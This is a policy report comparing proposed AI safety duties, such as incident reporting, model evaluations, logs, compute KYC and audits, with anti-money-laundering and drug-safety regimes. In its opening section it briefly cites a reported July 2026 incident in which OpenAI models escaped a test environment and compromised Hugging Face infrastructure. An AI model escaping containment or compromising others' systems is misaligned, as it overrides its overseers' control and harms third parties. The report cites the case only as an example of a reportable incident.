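# How feasible are proposed AI safety requirements? Evidence from anti-money-laundering, drug-safety and GDPR compliance

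## What do AI safety requirements ask for, and what makes one workable?

AI safety requirements are legal duties that governments place on companies that develop powerful AI models or rent out the computers needed to train them. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law on the largest models in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled largely on California's. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted guidance on one of these duties, the reporting of serious incidents. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), the draft guidance describes reporting as a way to warn authorities early, hold companies accountable, get problems corrected promptly and build public trust.

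Whether an AI safety requirement is workable depends largely on routine tasks. Someone inside a company has to notice an event, recognise that the law covers it, write it down and send it to an official who can understand it and has the power to respond. Banks, drug manufacturers and organisations that hold personal data have had similar duties for years or decades. Their record gives some basis for estimating how long equivalent systems for AI would take to build, what they would cost and how they would probably fail.

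Five kinds of duty recur in the laws and proposals. Incident reporting rules require a company to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office (Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, 2026). A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run such tests, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Logs are automatic, time-stamped records of what a system did, and software that ranks job applicants in Europe will have to keep them. An audit trail links records so that an outsider can reconstruct who decided what, when and on what evidence.

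The other two duties, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and independent audits, involve parties outside the company. KYC, a term from banking, means verifying who a customer is and who controls it. A cloud provider under a KYC duty would do this before renting a foreign firm the chips for a large training run. In an independent audit, an outside body examines whether the company complies. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for an audit every year.

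Other obligations appear more often in written rules and proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine include obligations to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. A company with a good drafting team can write and publish a framework. Reports, tests, logs, customer checks and audits are harder because the work is ongoing and outsiders must be able to rely on the results.

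### The law in December 2026

Who must comply depends on size or on use. The three state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Several duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Only a few companies currently pass both thresholds, according to *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the accounting firm KPMG.

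The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models. Developers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use. Examples include AI that employers use to select staff and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product.

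| Duty | Legal source | Who must comply | Deadline | Date of effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | 2 August 2026 | In force, probably with little effect before December 2027 |
| Incident reporting | EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the Code | 2 August 2025 | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
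| Incident reporting | California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| Incident reporting | New York RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 1 January 2027 | Enacted |
| Model evaluation | EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Before release and afterwards | 2 August 2025 | In force |
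| Model evaluation, as part of a published risk framework | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Report with each new model | California 2026; New York 2027; Illinois 2028 (1 January each) | California in force; others enacted |
| Logs | EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Continuous; keep for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Postponed |
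| KYC for compute | US Commerce Department rule proposed in January 2024 | US cloud providers | On opening a foreign customer's account | None | Proposal |
| Independent audit | Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly | 1 January 2028 | Enacted |
| Independent audit and incident reporting | "Great American AI Act" | Developers of the largest models | Audits twice a year | None | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

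Very few of these requirements have an operating history. California's law has been in force for eleven months. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to narrow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align it with California's law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

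The three states also differ in who receives the reports. A developer will report to an emergency services office in California, a new office inside the financial regulator in New York, and both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. A developer could have 72 hours to report an event in two of the states and 15 days to report the same event in the third.

### What the EU postponed

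In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections cover how systems are classified as high-risk, the requirements for those systems (including logging) and the obligations of the companies that supply or use them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

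Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents, is in a different chapter. The Omnibus does not change its date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives as 2 August 2026. Under the Omnibus, however, companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will mostly report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

For now, though, the duty may bind almost nobody. It covers only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The amended Article 111 supports this reading. Apart from the outright prohibitions, it applies the Act to a high-risk system already on the market only if the maker significantly changes the design after the new date. (Suppliers to public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) This reading is an inference from the structure of the text,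 and an authority could answer that the Act's list of high-risk uses already shows which systems are meant. But a company that received a demand for an Article 73 report in 2026 would have a good argument against having to provide one.

The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, both of which bear directly on feasibility. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated that month. The Commission had to publish guidance for companies on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September, but the final version was still missing when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* was compiled after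 the Omnibus appeared. At that point only five member states (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had fully notified the single points of contact that the Act requires, and three more notifications were provisional.

The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed, and the Commission has begun to use them. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

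### Federal preemption

It is also uncertain whether federal law will preempt, or displace, the American state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some federal funding for the states at risk. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow legislation. California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs despite the order.

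The most detailed plan in Congress is the "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would undergo audits twice a year, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

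As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the three state laws. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal move since the executive order, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), though a court might disagree. Even so, a developer would be unwise to delay its preparations in the hope of preemption. Dunne reads the federal draft as the states' own regime with a product-safety scheme added, and the state laws already let developers satisfy the incident duty through federal rules that are at least as strict. Preemption would change the dates, the penalties and who receives the reports, but a company would need much the same staff and records.

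### The parts of a compliance system

Those staff and records, together with the related software and procedures, make up a compliance system, which an organisation uses to meet a legal duty and to show that it has done so. The system has eight parts, which are easiest to see in a long-established field such as anti-money-laundering. Suppose the owner of a café pays $9,500 in cash into a US bank account on Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,700 on Friday.

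The *trigger* is the legal condition that starts the duty. US banks must report transactions that they suspect involve crime or an attempt to dodge the reporting rules. Banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000 automatically, so a run of deposits just under that amount is a familiar sign of dodging. In the *detection* step, the bank's monitoring software matches the deposits to a known pattern and raises an alert, which a person must review. An analyst then builds the *record* from the account history and what the bank learned about the owner when the account opened. If the café has been selling food at a festival all week, the alert is a false positive, and the analyst closes it and notes why.

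If no such explanation turns up, a compliance officer makes the *decision* whether the suspicion is strong enough to report. If it is, the bank files its *report*, a suspicious activity report (SAR), on a standard electronic form, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts, and is not allowed to tell the customer. The *recipient* is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps the reports in a database that investigators can search. The *check* comes months later, when government examiners sample both the alerts the bank closed and the reports it filed, looking for cases it should have reported. If they find many, the *penalty* may be a fine, an order to rebuild the whole system or, in the worst cases, prosecution.

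The AI laws have most of these parts, in uneven detail. For the trigger, Illinois starts its 72-hour clock when the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event arose from the developer's internal use of a model. The EU Code is the most specific about who decides. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The state laws cover detection least and leave it largely to the company.

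### Five tests of a workable duty

A duty can have all eight parts and still yield nothing useful. It has a credible operational design if it passes five tests.

1. Staff can apply the trigger with facts they have. The person who first sees an event has hours or days to classify it. A cash deposit has an amount and a date. Article 73 turns on whether an AI system caused a harm, or whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did, and the harm may have happened at a customer's site that the developer has never seen. Staff who cannot tell whether a trigger applies will either report nearly everything or wait for certainty that never comes.

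2. The needed data exist. Banks would keep ledgers even if no law asked them to, so the evidence for a suspicious transaction is usually there already. With AI the relevant record may sit with another company, or nobody may have kept it. American state law does little to fill that gap: Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) shows a duty to retain for five years whatever a developer redacts from its published documents, which preserves paperwork and says little about what a model did.

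3. There is a common form and channel. Without one, an authority cannot count reports or compare them, and a company with users in several places writes the same account several times. The EU has had a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk since November 2025. This is probably the cheapest defect to repair.

4. The recipient can read and act on what arrives. A report that no one with the right skills opens has cost money and protected nobody. Under Article 73 a national authority has seven days from notification to take appropriate measures, a demanding schedule for countries that were still naming their authorities in the summer of 2026.

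5. Someone can discover omissions. If silence carries no risk, it will usually be the cheapest choice, and the most careful companies will look the most dangerous because they report the most. Bank examiners solve this by reading closed alerts. In November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations on AI developers still rest on the companies' own declarations. There are some remedies on the books. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who report dangers, New York will take incident reports from the public, and the Omnibus lets the AI Office enter premises and order access to systems, though only for the systems it supervises.

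Failures in the trigger or the data are the most serious, because no later step can make up for an event that nobody recognised or recorded. A weak recipient is mostly a budget and hiring problem, which takes years to fix but is familiar.

### Why banking, medicines and data protection

This report draws its evidence from three older regimes because each has run several of these parts at scale for long enough to show where they fail. Anti-money-laundering rules combine customer checks, private reporting and heavy penalties, which makes them the nearest precedent for KYC at cloud providers and for defensive reporting, in which firms file reports of little value to avoid being punished for not reporting. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, is relevant because AI developers also have products in wide use and harms whose cause is hard to establish. The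 EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest in subject, since it made technology companies document their decisions and report breaches within 72 hours. Dunne expects developers to follow the strictest state AI law everywhere, much as global companies adopted GDPR's rules worldwide.

Each comparison is only partial. Bank transfers have a standard form, with a sender, a receiver and a sum, but AI incidents do not. A medicine keeps the same formula for years and reaches patients through doctors who can report what they see, whereas AI developers change their models often and use some of them only in-house. GDPR covers millions of organisations, most of them small, while the state AI laws cover a few very rich ones, which should make supervision easier and any single failure more consequential.

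## What did anti-money-laundering rules take to build?

American banks' anti-money-laundering system took about half a century to build. Congress and the Treasury added one duty at a time, and each new duty relied on records and staff that banks already had because of earlier ones. The useful figure for estimating how long an AI duty would take is the time from a law's enactment until banks complied with it and officials could use the results.

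### From statute to working system

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people who made them and keep records, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network's (FinCEN's) *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, but compliance stayed weak for another decade, even though the reporting rule had a simple numerical threshold. Compliance became routine only after the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty in 1985 to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks, and dozens of other banks then admitted lapses of their own.

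A 1986 act made money laundering a federal crime, banned "structuring" (splitting deposits to stay under the reporting threshold), and required banks to set up procedures to monitor their own compliance. Congress created the duty to file SARs in 1992, but banks only began filing on the common form in April 1996. According to FinCEN's chronology of the regime, electronic filing opened in 2002, but by March 2005 only 40% of SARs arrived that way. Federal examiners got a common manual in 2005, nine years after the first SARs, and FinCEN made electronic filing compulsory in 2012.

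The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, required banks to verify who their customers are, and the rules followed in 2003. A rule requiring banks to verify the beneficial owners of corporate customers, meaning the people who own or control them, took longer. FinCEN opened a consultation in 2012, issued the final rule in May 2016 and gave banks two years to comply.

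| Duty | Law or final rule | In operation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large cash transactions | 1970 | Routine after 1985 | About 15 years |
| File SARs | 1992 | April 1996 | About 4 years |
| Verify customers' identity | 2001 | 2003 | 2 years |
| Verify owners of corporate customers | 2016 | May 2018 | 2 years, or 6 from the first consultation |
| Report company owners to a federal register | January 2021 | January 2024 to March 2025 | 3 years, then mostly abolished |

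Even the two-year gaps occurred under favourable conditions. Banks already opened accounts face to face, kept customer files and employed compliance officers, so they were extending a working system. Most proposed AI safety requirements have no such system to build on.

The company-ownership register shows a different risk, that the government can narrow a requirement after building the system for it. Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies, according to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* (2026). The detailed rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), took 21 months, and the register opened in January 2024. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report, at a first-year cost of roughly $22.7 billion. Courts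 blocked and restored the deadline several times in the winter of 2024–25. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies through an interim rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

The Treasury made that exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported (U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October, arguing that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the statute, and asked the court to halt the deletion (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026)). Banks must still find out who owns their corporate customers (Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026)), so each bank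 now collects for itself what a register could have collected once. AI developers watching the fight over federal preemption may notice that companies that waited to file saved the money early filers had spent for nothing.

International pressure sped up some of these steps. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, published forty recommendations in 1990, and its members inspect one another against them. The recommendations have no legal force, but foreign banks are more suspicious of customers from countries on FATF's list of deficient jurisdictions. The United States still took a decade to act after a 2006 FATF review faulted it on beneficial ownership. The EU adopted its first anti-money-laundering directive in 1991 but left supervision to national authorities for more than thirty years. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in July 2025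 and will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms from 2028. The AI Act put a central office in charge of the largest models from the start, which may help the EU avoid a similar delay.

### How a bank monitors transactions

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) describes the daily work in detail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, visited 11 banks and credit unions in 2019 for the report.

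Monitoring starts when a customer opens an account. Staff collect a name, address, date of birth and tax number, ask what the account is for, and do the same for the owners if the customer is a company. This takes about half an hour for a person and over an hour for a business. A second employee, often the compliance officer, checks for gaps and warning signs. The bank then assigns a risk rating, which determines how closely it will watch the account. A café that takes cash would normally rate higher than a nurse with a monthly salary, and a money-transfer shop higher still.

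The bank next writes rules for its software. One rule might flag any account with three cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 in a week, which would catch the café owner from the previous section. Simple systems apply the same limits to everyone, while adaptive systems compare a transaction with the customer's own history and with similar customers. One small community bank paid about $7,200 a year for software with fixed rules, while a larger bank paid about $33,000 for adaptive software. The three smallest banks had no monitoring software and relied on staff to notice odd behaviour and read daily printouts.

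Most of the software's alerts do not lead to an investigation. GAO found that one community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs. If the account's history does not explain a transaction, an investigator looks further and may ask the customer where the money came from. Many banks had been nervous about such conversations because of the ban on revealing a SAR. In September 2026 regulators said in a joint statement that banks may discuss the underlying facts and transactions with customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

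If the bank decides to report, it fills in coded fields and writes a narrative explaining its suspicion. It usually has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect. If the customer stays and the activity continues, banks have customarily filed again about every 90 days.

Feedback, the last step, is the weakest. A bank can count how many alerts from each rule ended in a SAR and adjust its limits, but it seldom learns whether a SAR helped anyone. So banks tune their software to predict their own filings rather than crime. When Congress overhauled the law at the start of 2021, 25 years after banks began filing SARs, it asked for "more routine and systemic" feedback among banks, regulators and police (FinCEN, 2026). An AI incident authority could avoid the same delay by planning from its first day how it will respond to companies' reports.

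### What compliance costs

GAO picked eleven banks with assets near the middle of their size group, leaving out any that regulators had recently disciplined. It estimated each bank's costs by multiplying staff hours by pay, then adding spending on software and outside vendors. The hours came partly from the banks' own estimates, and the totals exclude office space, equipment and fines. GAO did not judge whether the programmes worked, and its sample cannot represent the whole industry.

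In 2018, the direct costs of compliance ranged from about $14,000 at one of the smallest institutions to about $21 million at one of the largest. Smaller institutions spent a larger share of their operating expenses on compliance, about 2% at the three smallest compared with about 0.6% at the three largest. Customer checks accounted for 29% of compliance costs on average and reporting for 28%. Checking a new account cost $15 on average.

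Of the two main kinds of report, cash reports have a fixed trigger and cost between $3 and $12 each to complete. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) require judgement and cost between about $300 and $18,000 each. The cheapest SARs came from a bank that mostly reported structuring, a familiar pattern that took its staff less than two hours per case. The most expensive came from a small bank that spent about 80 hours on each of two reports of suspected fraud involving older customers. An AI incident with an uncertain cause will usually be more like the fraud cases than the structuring cases.

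About 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting went on monitoring and investigating, and only about 7% on completing and filing the report. Most of the cost of reporting AI incidents would likewise go on finding out what had happened, so a standard form would save companies little, although it would help the authority.

Banks must also have their programmes independently tested. Nine of the 11 banks hired outside auditors, who charged about $14,000 on average. The two largest used their own audit teams, at $400,000 to $600,000 a year. New duties also had start-up costs. One very large bank spent about $3.7 million preparing for the beneficial-ownership rule. Two senior employees worked on the project for two years, and about 4,000 staff had to be trained. A small credit union that opened a single company account spent less than $100.

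Few official figures have been published since then. In September 2025 FinCEN proposed a survey of compliance costs at non-bank firms such as casinos and money transmitters, which suggests that the Treasury still lacked good numbers for them. Industry estimates are much larger. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, reported in 2018 that 19 of its members employed 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion a year on this work and on sanctions checks. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, put worldwide costs at about $274 billion for 2022 and $206 billion for 2023, based on surveys. Real spending is unlikely to have fallen by a quarter in one year, so the drop probably comes mostly from the survey method.

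### What the reports yield

Banks, casinos, money transmitters and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SAR total was 4.3 million three years earlier. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million SARs, using FinCEN data for the calendar year. Banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million of these.

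Critics most often cite a figure from the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey of 19 banks. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of SARs that led to any inquiry from law enforcement was 4%. The Institute wanted lighter rules, but the 4% figure is plausible for its members, which were very large banks.

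Estimates of criminal money recovered look worse. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that EU authorities froze or seized about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated about 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the rules reduce criminal finances worldwide by less than 0.1% and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times recoveries. Both calculations divide by an estimate of total criminal income, which nobody can measure. Pol also extrapolated his cost figure from industry surveys, and Europol's figures cover all recovered assets, including those recovered without a bank's report. Neither calculation includes laundering that criminals never attempted because of the rules. Still, recoveries would look large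 only if the estimates of criminal income were at least ten times too high.

Defenders of the system reply that a SAR is mainly an entry in an archive. An investigator who opens a case in 2026 can search the suspect's name and find a report from 2021 that no one acted on when it came in. The bank may never hear about the search, so a count of inquiries misses this use. GAO surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding open cases. FinCEN's database now serves 464 agencies.

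The tax authority's criminal investigators provide a cleaner test because they separately count cases where a bank report exists and cases that began with one. In fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one bank report on the main subject, but only 11.7% began with such a report. The first figure overstates the archive's value, since anyone who runs a cash business will probably have a cash report on file, while the second understates it, since a report can supply a missing account or associate partway through a case. SARs started nine in ten of the cases that began with a report, or about one in ten of all the unit's new investigations.

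FinCEN also cites a user survey in which 91% of people who search the data found it valuable. About 1,400 users answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the result. GAO noted that a conviction cannot be traced back to one report, and several agencies do not try to record whether reports helped. Access was also uneven, because local police without a direct connection had to request searches and supply a case number, so they could not search for new leads.

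The archive argument is persuasive for banking because an investigator nearly always has a name to search for. It applies only partly to AI. An AI incident report describes a product failure, and a later reader would want to find similar failures across companies. That requires a common way of classifying failures, which free-text narratives do not provide.

### Why high fines can make reports less useful

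A bank may be fined heavily for failing to report a money launderer but loses almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer. The economist Előd Takáts analyzed the effects of this imbalance in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper.

In a simplified version of the model, the bank looks at a transaction and forms a view of the probability, p, that it is money laundering. Reporting costs the bank c. If the bank says nothing and the money turns out to be criminal, the authorities discover the omission with probability q and impose a fine F. The expected cost of silence is therefore p × q × F, and the bank reports whenever

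p > c / (q × F).

Suppose a report costs a bank $500, and a crime it fails to report has a 5% chance of being discovered and leading to a $1 million fine. The bank then reports any transaction it thinks has more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $100 million, the threshold drops to 0.01%.

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 transactions. A thousand look odd, and 5% of these are criminal. The other 99,000 look ordinary, and about 0.05% of them are criminal, so each group contains about 50 criminal transactions. Under the lower fine, the bank reports only the thousand odd ones. Under the higher fine, it reports all 100,000. If the police can investigate 200 reports, picked at random, they will find about ten criminal transactions under the lower fine and probably none under the higher one. The higher fine gets every criminal transaction reported, but the reports no longer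 show which transactions looked suspicious. It also removes the reason for careful monitoring, because a bank that intends to report everything doesn't need to work out how likely each transaction is to be criminal.

Abolishing fines would not help either, since banks would then have no reason to report. A moderate fine works best. Takáts suggested combining lower fines with a fee for each report, so that banks would bear some of the cost of useless ones. He cited the United States, where fines and filings had climbed while money-laundering prosecutions fell. This pattern fits his argument, but federal investigators also moved to counter-terrorism after 2001, which could explain part of the fall.

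The model assumes that a report carries one bit of information, filed or not filed, and that officials have limited time to read. Actual SARs contain a narrative, and investigators can search them for a given name, so excess reports do less damage than the model predicts. They still cost money to produce and expose innocent customers' affairs to hundreds of agencies. A law that penalizes AI developers for late or missing reports but not for useless ones would invite defensive reporting.

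### TD Bank

The largest recent anti-money-laundering failure in American banking came from too little reporting. In October 2024 TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian group, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. It agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to several agencies, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN, and a bank regulator capped the growth of its assets.

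The bank had monitoring software, trained analysts and a compliance department, but from January 2018 to April 2024 the software did not monitor about 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth some $18.3 trillion. The monitoring excluded all domestic electronic transfers through the main clearing network and most cheques. Managers knew of gaps and held the compliance budget roughly flat while the bank grew. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023. One moved over $470 million, largely in cash, and its leader gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. In another scheme, employees opened accounts and issued cash cards that helped launder about $39 million to Colombia.

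An examiner who samples closed alerts will not find transactions that the monitoring software never read, because those transactions produced no alerts. Finding them requires comparing a list of everything the bank processes with a list of what the software reads. An AI developer that monitors its public chatbot but not the models its own staff use could have the same gap, and its incident reports would not reveal it.

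The case also complicates Takáts's argument. Regulators had already fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity connected with a fraud, but the bank still did not build a working system. Banks respond to the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, and a bank that never looks for suspicious activity creates little evidence of what it missed. In a smaller case, FinCEN fined the broker-dealer UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for wilful violations, after an earlier penalty of $14.5 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

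### Customers whom banks drop

Banks can also reduce their compliance costs by refusing customers who are expensive to monitor. *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (ABA Banking Journal, 2018) reported that, in a GAO survey of banks along the south-western border of the United States, an estimated 80% had closed accounts over money-laundering concerns. An estimated 80% had also limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because these customers attracted regulators' attention, and both figures have a margin of error of 11 percentage points (regreport.info, 2018). In a later GAO survey, 40 of 86 banks that served money transmitters had closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Some customers had failed to supply information, and others no longer earned the bank enough to cover the cost of checking them.

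The 2020 study found banks weighing the same costs when choosing customers and services. At least six of the 11 banks refused money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses, and five did not offer online banking, partly for compliance reasons. One small bank decided against opening a branch near a college campus because monitoring the many international students there would cost too much. Only one bank charged its risky customers a fee to cover the extra work.

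Some of these closures were surely correct, since a customer's refusal to say who owns the business is a fair reason for concern. But the surveys don't distinguish them from closures where lawful businesses lost an account because of their trade or location. People who send money abroad may then turn to cash couriers, where no bank sees the payment. Cloud providers would have the same incentive to drop small foreign customers if a KYC rule made them costly to keep.

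### Reform in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have begun to remove work they consider wasteful. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that deposits close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, so a bank would have to report the café owner's three deposits only if it saw some further sign of evasion. They also said the law does not require a bank to document a decision not to file, which saves time but leaves examiners with fewer notes.

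The broader plan appeared in April 2026. According to FinCEN's (2026) summary, banks would direct more effort to higher-risk customers. Once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could bring certain actions against it only for the most serious deficiencies. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July that would focus on "significant or systemic" failures. Between 2015 and 2018, examiners cited about 23% of banks a year, mostly for technical violations, and many of those citations would presumably disappear. TD's failures would count as serious under almost any definition, but it is less clear whether examiners who may no longer press banks over small gaps would learn of large ones in time.

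Other changes narrow the system in minor ways. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to let banks stop verifying a company's owners every time it opens another account, which would make permanent the relief it had already granted (Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026)). FinCEN also withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. It has delayed until 2028 a rule that would bring investment advisers into the system.

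The law firm Orrick expects FinCEN's April proposal to leave the essential structure of banks' programmes unchanged (*FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements*, 2026). Banks would still need the four elements that Congress listed in 1992: internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent tests.

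## How well does drug-safety reporting work?

Medicines regulators can say what became of the reports they received, which financial regulators mostly cannot. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, which received 1.77 million reports in 2025. That year, an expert committee assessed 60 suspected risks and recommended new warnings or advice for 26 of them, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). This kind of reporting works well for detecting rare and striking injuries but badly when a medicine makes a common illness somewhat more common, so regulators needed other data to detect those risks.

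### From thalidomide to a shared format

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, independently linked it to severe limb defects in newborns, and the manufacturers withdrew it. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children. Doctors had been seeing the injuries for over a year, but each saw only a handful and nobody was collecting reports of them.

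The United Kingdom opened its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected drug reactions to one office. The Netherlands and Denmark were also among the first countries with such schemes, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. The World Health Organization began pooling national reports in 1968, and the oldest entries in the American database date from 1969.

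Each country still had its own definitions and deadlines for companies. A working group of companies and regulators produced a common paper form by 1990. That year, regulators and industry bodies from Europe, Japan and the United States also founded the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH agreed on definitions of "serious" and "unexpected" reactions in 1994, in its E2A guideline, and on an electronic format for reports, E2B, in 1997. MedDRA, a shared medical vocabulary for describing reactions, followed in 1999. The shared paper form came 26 years after the first Yellow Cards, and the shared electronic format came 33 years after them.

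EU rules that have applied since July 2012 created the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, an expert committee that assesses suspected risks, and required every member state to accept reports directly from patients.

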